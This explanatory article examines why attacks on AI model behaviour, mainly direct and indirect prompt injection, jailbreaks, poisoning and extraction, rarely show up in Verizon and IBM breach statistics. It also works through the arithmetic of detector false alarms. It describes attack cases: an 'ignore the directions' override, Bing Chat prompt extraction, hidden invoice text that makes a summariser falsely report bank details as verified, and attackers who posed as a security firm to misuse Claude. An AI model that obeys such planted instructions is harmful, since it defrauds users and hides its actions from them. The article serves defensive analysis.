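# Why attacks on AI model behaviour rarely appear in breach statistics

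## What is model-level exploitation, and how does it differ from an ordinary hack?

Model-level exploitation means causing harm by manipulating an AI model's behaviour through its inputs, training data or outputs, without using a flaw in the software around it. An attacker might want the model to leak data, take an action its owner never asked for, or mislead an employee into acting on false information. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and office assistants, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

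In an ordinary hack, by contrast, somebody steals a key, finds a database left open to the internet, or exploits a missing check in a program. Breach statistics, the periodic counts of security failures that companies and public bodies publish, took shape around events like these, and attacks on model behaviour rarely appear in them. Yet the people who defend AI systems don't consider such attacks unusual. Microsoft's *Detecting analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) lists prompt abuse, meaning inputs crafted to push an AI system into unintended behaviour, among the most common real-world failures. Either the attacks are rarer than the defenders think or the statistics miss them, and the way the attacks work makes the second explanation at least plausible.

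### The parts of an AI product

A firm that sells an AI assistant seldom builds all of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a common arrangement in which developers train a small number of foundation models on very large collections of data, and other firms build a wide range of applications on top of them. The application's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that sets out the model's job. When a user asks a question, the application may also fetch relevant documents, such as emails or web pages, and add them alongside the question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Some applications also give the model tools. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function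 such as a search or a file read. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. An application that acts through tools in this way, for example by sending email or running code, is an agent. These parts run alongside familiar software such as a login page, a database and a mail server.

The model receives all of these parts as one run of text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* illustrates this with a translation app that the data scientist Riley Goodside used in September 2022, when he brought the problem to public attention. The system prompt is an instruction to translate English into French. When a user types a greeting, the app joins it to the prompt, and the model returns the greeting in French. If the user instead types an order to ignore the directions above and print a taunt, the app still does exactly what its programmer wrote, joining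 the order to the prompt in the same way, and the model prints the taunt.

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to prompt injection, and the two share a cause, since data and instructions travel together in both. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the fix does not carry over. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can mark a user's entry as a value and the engine will never run it. An LLM makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). David C therefore doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection, and suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy",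 a component that an outsider can manipulate into using privileges the outsider lacks.

The difference affects both how attacks are counted and how they are defended against. An SQL flaw sits in a particular piece of code, which an engineer can find, catalogue and patch. A prompt injection may succeed even though no line of code is defective, in which case security teams have no flaw of the kind they usually list.

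### The main kinds

The central case of model-level exploitation is what Microsoft calls "inference manipulation", an attack that changes a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. The term comes from Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, which the company uses to sort reported flaws in its own products. The next user gets a normal answer if the attacker's text is not in the model's input.

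The main form of model-level exploitation is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats a piece of text as an instruction. In a direct injection, the user types that text, as in the translation app. The user may want to misuse the application's tools or extract confidential information that the application gave the model. IBM recounts how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its standing instructions. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack called prompt extraction, but Microsoft's classification puts it out of scope.

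In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in a document, email or web page that the model will read on someone else's behalf. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against real systems, including Bing's chat. They noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the one typing. Here the attacker never uses the application directly, and the victim is often its legitimate user.

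A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a subset of direct attacks, while IBM treats jailbreaking and injection as separate techniques that attackers sometimes combine. Two organisations using these definitions would report different numbers of injections from the same events. Jailbreaks are the better-known problem, but Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* rates indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can give an outsider access to privileged information.

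Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Developers gather this data from many public sources, so an attacker has many places to plant something.

Extraction attacks instead take information out of the model. An attacker can use suitable questions to get a model to reproduce passages of its training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes linked it to the wrong person. An attacker can also use a model's answers to infer how it works, or to build a copy with equivalent abilities.

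Model stealing shows most clearly how model-level exploitation differs from an ordinary hack. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* classifies copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, but reconstructing the model through its normal question-and-answer interface as model stealing. The owner may lose much the same thing either way, but only the first method relies on a configuration mistake.

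### What breaks, and who notices

A controlled test by the security company Barracuda illustrates a conventional payment fraud. IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* reports that the testers took over an executive's account by stealing a session token, the string by which a server recognises someone who has already logged in. From her real mailbox, they asked the finance team to change the bank details on a pending payment of $247,500. According to Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), they also set up a forwarding rule to hide the finance team's replies from the executive. An AI assistant helped them find the invoice and clean up afterwards, but they had compromised the account, and the assistant followed the instructions of whoever controlled it. An investigator would look for the stolen session and the forwarding rule,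 and the executive could flatly deny making the request.

The same three questions get less comfortable answers for attacks on a model.

| Attack | What gave way | What an investigator might find | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover (conventional) | A credential | Strange log-ins, new mailbox rules | The account's owner, the IT department |
| Direct prompt injection | The priority of the developer's instructions | The conversation, if the operator kept it | The operator |
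| Indirect prompt injection | The separation of document from instruction | The planted text, if it still exists | The user, who may see only a normal-looking answer |
| Jailbreak | The model's refusals | The conversation, if the operator kept it | The operator; the user is the attacker |
| Data poisoning | The integrity of the training data | A few altered items among a great many | The developer, if a test happens to set off the bad behaviour |
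| Extraction of data or abilities | The secrecy of what the model learned | A series of questions, each perhaps harmless | The operator; seldom the people in the data |

Conventional thefts can also go unnoticed, because copying a database leaves the original in place. Attacks on models do leave evidence if operators keep records. David C advises operators to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, partly because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can reveal them. Still, an unexpected forwarding rule in a mailbox looks odd even to someone who isn't looking for an attack, while a slightly wrong summary does not.

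Indirect injection is the hardest case in the table because a hijacked assistant can act with the user's own credentials (Microsoft, 2025), so an access log may show an authorised person doing an authorised thing. The user may not notice either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which a successful attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models by now. These figures come from people trying hard in a contest and don't measure how often criminals try, but they do show that an attack can succeed while staying hidden from the user on every model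 tested.

### A fictional case: the accounts-payable assistant

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer gives its accounts-payable staff an assistant that summarises emails from suppliers. An email arrives in the name of a regular supplier, with an invoice and new bank details. It also contains text, invisible to human readers, that instructs any AI system processing the message to report that the new details have been verified. The assistant's summary lists the invoice, the amount and the new account, and says the details are verified. An employee then sends $40,000 to the new account, which belongs to a thief.

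The mail server delivered a message, the assistant summarised it, and the bank moved the money as the employee asked. The thief stole no password, and no software failed. The real supplier will probably be the first to notice, some weeks later, when its invoice is still unpaid.

Attackers have already tried something very close to this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that Barracuda published on October 7, 2026. One of its real-world examples is an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the AI summariser to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. The article doesn't name any company that paid. ReversingLabs, another security company, describes a test where researchers used invisible text to make an email summariser ignore the visible message and summarise the hidden one. These examples show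 that the mechanism is real, but not how often it leads to a loss.

It is also hard to say whether the fictional case is a security matter at all. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without a click from the victim, and as important if the victim has to click. An injection that only influences the output gets no severity rating; Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately, under its principles for responsible AI. The accounts-payable assistant only wrote a misleading sentence, and a person made the payment, so on a plain reading the case belongs in the last group. Microsoft's announcement of the scheme promised higher severity where a manipulated response reaches other users or feeds decisions that affect them, which would suggest the opposite, but it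 also named the classification itself as the authoritative text. Microsoft wrote these rules to sort flaws in its own products, and nobody has to apply them to a customer's loss. Even so, under these rules the classification of the same $40,000 loss would depend on whether the assistant changed the payment record itself or an employee did so on the assistant's word.

### Four steps to being counted

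For the fictional case to enter a statistic as what it was, four things have to happen in turn: someone notices, someone traces the loss to the model, someone reports it, and a statistician classifies it correctly. The counting rate, meaning the probability that an attack of a given kind ends as a correctly classified entry, is the product of the four chances, each taken on condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

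counting rate = P(notice) × P(trace | notice) × P(report | trace) × P(correct class | report)

When each step has only middling odds of success, the chance that all four succeed is small. As a hypothetical example, if each step succeeded half the time, one attack in sixteen, or about 6%, would get through.

1. Someone notices. An unpaid supplier will complain sooner or later. Had the hidden text only nudged the employee towards one supplier's offer over another's, there might be no complaint, and the loss would be missing from every statistic of any kind.

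2. Someone traces the loss to the model. The finance manager already has a satisfactory explanation, an employee who fell for a false invoice, and little reason to inspect the raw source of the email or ask what the assistant wrote that day. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that such manipulation can leave "little or no obvious trace".

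3. Someone reports it, with the model's part in it, to an outsider who keeps a count, such as an insurer, a regulator or the police. A company that wants its money back may report the theft and leave out the assistant, which adds nothing to the claim and may embarrass whoever bought it.

4. A statistician classifies it correctly. The obvious category for a false invoice that arrived by email is phishing or payment fraud, and there the $40,000 would count towards the total with its cause missing. In the annual report of the telecoms company Verizon, which reserves the word "breach" for a confirmed disclosure of data, the case would not be a breach, because the thief took money and no data.

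## What do breach statistics count?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the nineteenth in an annual series, covers 31,861 security incidents, of which 22,625 were breaches. The company's analysts collect cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers, and add their own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents. They label every case using VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), a common set of terms describing who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it.

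In this vocabulary, an incident compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which disclosure of data is confirmed, not just possible. Requiring confirmation can change the number of breaches considerably. In the 2025 edition, 82% of incidents involving lost or stolen devices and documents were breaches, compared with 17% (88 of 525) in the 2026 edition. Verizon suggests that part of the drop may be because some owners could not establish whether anyone had looked at the data.

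### How a case gets in

Verizon includes a case only if it involved a confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The record must also include at least one category of action, such as hacking, and at least seven details across 34 fields, such as the type of attacker or the type of integrity loss. The event must fall between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025, and it must have harmed an organisation, so ransomware on a private person's laptop does not qualify.

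Verizon waives the seven-detail rule for confirmed breaches and for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. The waiver makes sense for a report about data breaches, but it means a theft of money needs more documentation than a theft of data to be included.

Many records have gaps, which the software that Verizon publishes for preparing VERIS records fills with "unknown". The report's analysts treat "unknown" as unmeasured and leave the case out of the sample for that question. Their chart of the specific kinds of asset that attackers hit, for instance, rests on 9,723 of the 22,625 breaches. This rule is sensible as long as the cases with gaps resemble the ones without, but it cannot correct a wrong answer. If an investigator records "phishing" for a loss that began with hidden text in an email, written for an AI assistant,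 no field is blank and the case stays in the sample as phishing. If the investigator doesn't know what happened, the record has no known action and is left out altogether.

Cases coded "other" do count, unlike those coded "unknown". "Other" means that the coder knew the answer but VERIS had no label for it. It was the second most common type of action in breaches, after ransomware. Verizon explains that it consists of hacking and malware that definitely occurred but that nobody could classify cleanly. Readers cannot tell whether any of these were attacks on models.

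Verizon also does not analyse samples of fewer than five cases, and for samples of fewer than 30 it gives only ranges and comparisons, not counts or percentages. If contributors had sent in 20 well-documented prompt injections, the analysts could not have published percentages for who carried them out or which industries they hit. This is good statistical practice, but it keeps a new kind of attack out of the detailed tables until a fair number of victims have recognised it.

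### Who never reaches the sample

Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, which covers only the chance variation from sampling. If contributors sent in more cases of the same kinds, the margin would shrink, but the data would still omit the kinds they never see. Verizon's analysts acknowledge that many breaches go unreported and that "many more are as yet unknown by the victim". They also describe their data as a sample of convenience, meaning that they use the cases they can get.

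Ransomware shows how much breach statistics can depend on which cases are easy to collect. Criminal groups publish their victims' names to pressure them, and Verizon now collects data in bulk from these public extortion campaigns. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, and Verizon's analysts warn that very common attacks like this one may be overrepresented because samples are so plentiful. The analysts also compared the groups' published lists with payments into known cryptocurrency wallets and found that the median group had received money from only about 9% of its supposed victims. They took this as a sign that the groups might be inventing a significant share of the victims they list. Someone who diverts a payment by manipulating an AI assistant has no comparable reason to publicise the attack.

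In an appendix to the report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take the 48% for their own chance of suffering a ransomware attack. It is a share of the cases in which the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, the record met the quality rules, and a contributor had access to it. These conditions are close to the four steps that make up the counting rate, but Martin-Vegue doesn't list tracing the loss to its cause as a separate step. He hardly needs to for ransomware, because the attacker encrypts the files and then sends a demand. Tracing may be the hardest of the four steps for an attack on a model.

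### Seven categories of action

VERIS sorts the causes of security incidents into seven categories of action. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of how someone classifying incidents might apply the definitions to an attack on a model. Verizon does not discuss the question.

| Category | What it covers | Could an attack on a model go here? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Getting past logical security mechanisms to access or harm an information asset | Yes, if the coder regards the model's instructions as a security mechanism |
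| Malware | Malicious software, script or code that runs on a device and changes how it works | Doubtful, because the planted text may be plain English |
| Social | Deceiving, manipulating or intimidating people | Yes, if the model's answer goes on to mislead a person |
| Misuse | Using entrusted resources or privileges for something they were not meant for | Yes, if an employee manipulates the employer's own assistant |
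| Error | Doing something wrongly, or failing to do it, by accident | Only if the investigator wrongly blames a careless employee |
| Physical | Threats that involve proximity, possession or force | No |
| Environmental | Natural events and hazards around the equipment | No |

These definitions do not exclude attacks on models. A coder could justify several categories for such an attack, depending on what they believe happened. Because a VERIS record can list more than one action, the coder might record the same case as both Hacking and Social.

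Deceiving a chatbot probably doesn't count as a Social action in VERIS, although it resembles one. A social attack in VERIS compromises an asset called a Person. Verizon describes this asset as the people who do an organisation's work, and jokingly adds "No AI chatbots allowed". A lie that counts as Social when it fools an employee would then need a different category when it fools the employee's AI assistant.

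An asset keeps its integrity in VERIS if it remains complete and unchanged from its authorised state, content and function. Verizon counts phishing that manipulates a user into clicking a link as a loss of integrity, so changing what a person does is enough. It is less clear whether a model loses integrity when one planted email distorts one answer, since the model is the same afterwards. Someone coding the incident could still argue for a loss, because the definition mentions function and also covers unauthorised insertion.

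The running text of the report never mentions prompt injection. The nearest reference is a line in the review of the year, under February 2025, about campaigns that jailbroke the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to generate malicious code. The CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a public catalogue of types of software security weakness, does have an entry that gives "prompt injection" as an alternative term. The entry lists the weakness's prevalence in AI technology as "Undetermined".

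Verizon also uses this catalogue, but for a different purpose. Its analysts took the known, exploited vulnerabilities that scanners had found at about 12,000 organisations and grouped them by underlying weakness. Memory errors were the most widespread, appearing at 89% of the organisations. The analysts counted only vulnerabilities listed in CVE, the public register of software flaws. A prompt injection that works without any defective code would not normally be listed there, so such a scan would miss it.

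VERIS changes over time. Verizon keeps the labels in a separate file, which it may update more often than the rest of the scheme. But a label for prompt injection helps a coder only if the case file mentions the model. Changing the labels can also shift the figures for other attacks. In 2026 Verizon added pretexting, in which an attacker uses a made-up story to manipulate a victim, to the list of initial routes into an organisation that it tracks. Stolen credentials then accounted for 13% of breaches on that measure, compared with 16% if pretexting had not been added.

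### What Verizon measured about AI

The report says a good deal about AI, but its longest passage on the subject concerns criminals who use AI as a tool rather than attacks on models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied data on 793 malicious users it took action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Half of them sought help with about 15 or more distinct attack techniques, and some with as many as 40 or 50. Most of the techniques were already well known, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in at most one known example of malicious software. Some of these users may have jailbroken Claude to get what they wanted, but the analysis classified the techniques they sought help with and did not count jailbreaks.

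Verizon compared this material with its breach data only on phishing. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into an organisation, yet its share of actual breaches had barely changed in several years. The analysts concluded that AI might not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in their sample. They added that fraud against individuals could have become more successful, but they could not measure this because the report does not cover such cases.

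A separate chapter covers "shadow AI", the use of AI services that an employer has not approved. The share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and 67% of users did so through non-company accounts. They sent source code to outside models more often than any other material. This can put confidential information at risk, but the staff are acting on their own initiative and nobody is manipulating a model.

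Verizon also reports on automated traffic from AI systems. It distinguishes crawlers, which collect training material, from fetchers, which retrieve a page because a user has asked a model about it. Fetcher traffic grew by 4% a month between May and December 2025. Because fetchers bring outside text to a model, this growth suggests more opportunities for indirect prompt injection. However, the chapter is about bandwidth and the protection of intellectual property, and does not measure how many of the pages contained planted instructions.

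Attacks on AI assistants rarely appear in the statistics partly because the sample of incidents ends in October 2025 and therefore excludes anything attackers did in 2026. It is also possible that few organisations suffered serious harm from such attacks before then, and the report does not rule that out.

### IBM asks the victims

For its annual survey on the cost of data breaches, IBM instead questions organisations that have had a breach. Of the 602 it questioned in 2026, 21% (about 126) reported an attack on their AI models or applications. In 2025, 13% reported such an attack and a further 8% did not know whether they had suffered one.

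The "don't know" answers make it unclear how much of this apparently steep rise came from more attacks. If every organisation that did not know in 2025 had in fact suffered an attack, the true figure for that year would already have been 21%. Better knowledge alone could therefore in principle explain the whole increase. It would not be safe to assume that it did, particularly as organisations were also using more AI.

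IBM's 21% applies only to organisations that had a breach, so it does not mean that a fifth of all companies have suffered an attack on their AI. If, hypothetically, one company in twenty had a breach in a given year, 21% of those would be roughly 1% of all companies. The real share could be higher than such a calculation suggests, because IBM's sample would not include a company whose assistant was manipulated without a data breach.

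The category also covers much more than manipulation of models. It includes cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Someone who steals the key to a company's AI service, or finds its storage open to the internet, has exploited a conventional flaw in an AI product's security. The 21% therefore covers attacks on AI systems by any method, and the share that worked by manipulating a model's behaviour must be smaller unless nearly every respondent meant that kind of attack.

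IBM's percentage is also difficult to compare with anything in Verizon's report because IBM counts organisations and Verizon counts events. A company that suffered ten attacks is one case for IBM and up to ten for Verizon. But IBM asks about AI directly, so respondents can report an attack on a model without having to fit it into one of seven older categories, though they can only report attacks they know about.

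### The $40,000 under both sets of rules

The fictional manufacturer's loss of $40,000, which it paid to a thief after relying on its AI assistant, has a fair chance of counting as an incident under Verizon's rules. The report's social-engineering group expressly includes deception that gets money transferred to an attacker's account. Misleading the employee therefore counts as both a known action and a loss of integrity. Because the loss is not a breach, the record must include the seven details. An investigator who had only the obvious explanation could find about that many: an outside attacker, a financial motive, a social action, phishing as its type, email as the channel, a finance employee as the target and altered behaviour as the effect. The record would qualify without mentioning the AI assistant.

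If a contributor passed the case on, it would be counted among the 5,302 social-engineering incidents, specifically the 1,488 with no confirmed data disclosure. The total would be correct, but the recorded cause of this incident would be incomplete.

Coders might not even agree on the type of deception. Verizon now distinguishes phishing, where the attacker sends a message and waits, from pretexting, where the attacker is in a live exchange with the victim. A single false invoice would therefore be phishing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *action.social.variety.Pretexting*, part of a project that maps VERIS to another security vocabulary, reproduces an earlier definition, in which pretexting differs from phishing in that the victim hands over no data. One of its examples is a changed bank account. Under that definition, the invoice would be pretexting. If coders could put a familiar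 fraud under either label, they are unlikely to label an unfamiliar one consistently.

Small changes to the story would change how it is classified. If the assistant had altered the payment record itself, no person would have been deceived and Hacking would be the nearest category. If the hidden text had made the assistant email the manufacturer's supplier list to a stranger, the case would be a breach and would not need seven details to be counted. But the mail log might show only that an employee's account had sent the list. An investigator could easily conclude that the employee had chosen the wrong recipient, which VERIS calls misdelivery and which accounts for 61% of Verizon's error cases, or might suspect the employee of deliberate misuse. Either way, the incident would be recorded as an employee's action even though an outsider had caused it.

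IBM's survey would probably miss the original case, because a loss without a breach would not put the manufacturer in the sample. Even if an unrelated breach did, the person answering the questions would still have to know about the hidden text.

### How unequal counting distorts a share

Conventional attacks also go uncounted. A breach report whose totals are too low can still get the proportions about right, but only if conventional attacks and attacks on model behaviour have the same chance of being counted.

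Let s be the true share of attacks that are model-level, m the counting rate for those attacks, and c the counting rate for conventional ones. Out of N attacks, sN are model-level and smN of them end up correctly counted. The other (1 − s)N are conventional, and (1 − s)cN of them are counted. N cancels out, which leaves:

observed share = sm / (sm + (1 − s)c)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of attacks are model-level. Victims notice a fifth of these, trace half of the ones they notice, and report 40% of the ones they trace. Half of those reports are classified correctly. The share of model-level attacks that are counted, m, is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Suppose the share of conventional attacks that are counted, c, is 40%. Of 10,000 attacks, 3,000 are model-level, of which 60 are counted, and 7,000 are conventional, of which 2,800 are counted. The observed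 share of model-level attacks is therefore 60 out of 2,860, or 2.1%.

The published share would be the same if only 2.1% of attacks were model-level and both kinds of attack were counted at the same rate. Someone who sees only that share cannot tell whether model-level attacks are rare or are common but mostly uncounted.

The formula is easier to use when rewritten in odds, the number of model-level attacks for each conventional one:

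observed odds = true odds × (m / c)

The distortion therefore depends only on the ratio between the two counting rates. If both rates doubled, the total would double but the observed share would stay the same. The same equation also gives the true share behind an observed share of 2.1% if the ratio is known.

| Conventional attacks are more likely to be counted by a factor of | True model-level share behind an observed 2.1% |
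|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 9.7% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 50 | 52% |

Verizon publishes no estimate of either counting rate. Its report also includes no observed share for model-level attacks, so there is no figure to apply the correction to.

So far the calculation has treated model-level attacks as missing unless they are correctly counted. The $40,000 case suggests that many would appear under another heading. In the invented example, victims notice 600 of the 3,000 model-level attacks and trace 300 of them to a model. They report 120 of those 300, and coders misclassify 60 of the reported attacks as conventional. If victims also report 40% of the 300 losses they noticed but never traced to a model, that adds 120 cases that all look conventional. The conventional column then contains 180 model-level attacks, three times as many as the model-level column.

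The observed share falls only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.0%. The problem is larger for someone who uses the conventional column to decide what to defend against. A company might respond to a rise in phishing losses by giving its staff more training in spotting false emails, even though some of the losses came from text that no employee could see.

Changes in counting can also look like changes in crime. If victims noticed twice as many of the attacks on models, m would rise from 2% to 4% and the observed share from 2.1% to 4.1%, with no change in what attackers did. The observed share can also fall when statisticians get better at finding conventional attacks. Verizon's larger contributor base and bulk collection of extortion cases may well have had this effect. If such improvements raised c from 40% to 60%, the observed share in the example would fall from 2.1% to 1.4%.

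For some attacks on models, m could exceed c. Verizon notes that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its data, and an attack that makes a well-known AI product do something alarming is likely to attract more publicity than another stolen password. If m did exceed c for such attacks, a count based on public reports would overstate their share. An attack that alters a sentence in an email summary is very unlikely to be counted, so a single value of m for all attacks on models would hide very large differences between them.

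## Why is a malicious request hard to tell from ordinary use?

Conventional security software often detects an attack before any person does. It looks for malformed network packets, files that match known malware, and repeated failed logins. An attack on a model can occur without any of these. It can arrive as ordinary text through the product's normal text input, and the model processes it like any other text.

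SQL injection also mixes instructions with data, but it gives a filter more to match because database languages have a strict grammar. To make a web form entry run as a command, an attacker usually has to type the punctuation that ends the value, followed by the command. People rarely have an innocent reason to enter this in a surname field. The name O'Brien contains an apostrophe, which can end a value, but no command follows it.

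English has no punctuation that marks a sentence as a command. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. He warns against relying on filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the line in endless ways. The applicant could instead write that the CV meets every requirement of the role, as many honest applicants do. Web pages are even harder to filter because, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++*, they are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text.

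### The same words from an auditor and a thief

Suppose someone asks a company's AI finance assistant to list every supplier whose bank details changed this quarter, with the old and new account numbers. An auditor looking for fraud might ask this, and so might a thief planning it. Their requests differ in who is asking, whether they have permission, and what they do with the answer. A filter that reads only the request has none of this information, however well it interprets the wording.

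OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether a security request is meant for defence or for harm, and gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. A user could write this about code that belongs to someone else. OpenAI's programme for giving security professionals freer access therefore relies on facts that the request doesn't contain. OpenAI says the programme is for work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

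Attackers can also make up the missing context. Anthropic describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when ordinary users make the same small requests, a provider can't resolve the ambiguity by getting better at judging each request alone. They argue that judging requests together helps only if the provider can tell which ones belong together.

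### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that is rarely wrong will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, and that a detector flags 90% of attacks (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of harmless requests unflagged (its specificity). It flags 9 of the 10 attacks, but also 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless requests, which is about 1,000. Only 9 of its about 1,009 alarms are real, or about one in 112.

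If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of all requests that are attacks, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Perfect sensitivity would add only one real alarm to the nine, so false alarms matter far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 9 harmless requests in a million, which requires a specificity of 99.9991%.

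An analyst then has to check the alarms. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to find nine attacks. A team with time for only 100 alarms, picked at random, would see 0.9 real attacks on average and have a 39% chance of seeing none. So although the detector catches 90% of the attacks, the team would notice only about 9% of them. Even that assumes the analyst can recognise a real attack after dismissing many false alarms, when its text may look just as ordinary.

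The operator could avoid needing an analyst by having the detector block everything it flags. The detector would then block about 1,000 legitimate requests along with the nine attacks, and still nobody would know which were the attacks.

The figure of ten attacks in a million is invented, but Chen and colleagues had an unusually direct view of real traffic because some of them work at Perplexity, an AI search company. They started with web pages that a web-browsing agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept pages that an AI classifier had marked as suspicious, along with a sample of those that matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages. Three AI models then judged twice whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and a page passed if at least four of the six votes were yes. Only 58,036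 pages (5.3%) passed.

This 5.3% suggests that false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones in actual use, as expected from the arithmetic. It doesn't measure how common injections are on the web, because a page that looked ordinary to both the classifier and the text patterns was never a candidate. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of any single detector, since it combines two ways of selecting pages and relies on other models as judges.

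Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect in *PIDS-Bench* for detectors they had trained. For their strongest detector, 89% of alarms were real when one input in ten was an injection, but only 7% were real when one input in a thousand was.

Alarms in conventional security can be much more reliable. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 alerts from one of Microsoft's threat detectors and found 80.1% correct. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, and customer feedback was sparse. The detector also appears to add alerts to incidents where other alerts had already been raised, and real attacks are much more common among those than in raw traffic. Its accuracy was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of a break-in, when there is little evidence and an attacker's login can look like an unusual but harmless one.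 Many attacks on models leave only that kind of evidence, because no break-in follows.

### How detectors do in tests

A detector's published score can be a poor guide to its performance in use. *PromptShield* (2025) tested the first version of Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta. At its normal setting, the detector caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 1%, but the detector then caught only 12.8% of injections. Meta had reported 71% at the same false-alarm rate in its own tests.

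Some newer detectors do much better, though their results vary widely between tests. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the kind of text that an agent's tools return, such as records and confirmation messages. The harmless examples came from replaying the correct tool calls in two simulated test suites with no attack present, so any alarm was false. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible suspicion score to a message confirming a password change. In the AgentDojo suite, it flagged about 30% of harmless outputs and would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

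With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, another public benchmark, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, although not the particular attacks used in the test. The training data also contained most of the attack texts that Liu planted in the second suite, but as short prompts, and PIGuard was no better at detecting those than attacks missing from its training data. Training on inputs of the same form seems to have mattered more than training on the same attacks.

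Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both suites, caught 82% and 100% of injections at the 1% setting. At its normal setting, it flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% of those in the other suite. These tests are too small to show that it could cope with rare attacks. When a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless cases, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 339 cases that is nearly 0.9%, or almost 9,000 false alarms per million harmless cases. To show that the rate is below 9 in a million, a tester would need about 330,000 harmless cases without an error.

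Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 9,175 pairs of web pages. Each pair was the same page with and without an injection, so a detector couldn't score well by learning which kinds of page tend to contain attacks. The table applies some of their results for pages in HTML, the code web pages are written in, to the example of ten attacks in a million. The sensitivities are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

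| Detector | Sensitivity | Harmless cases flagged | Real alarms, at ten attacks in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 112 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.35% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.32% | about 1 in 15,000 |

The two large models in the table received one standard prompt to look for injections, and a different prompt might have changed the balance between misses and false alarms. Chen and colleagues trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pages from the same benchmark, so it could score lower on unfamiliar text, as PIGuard did.

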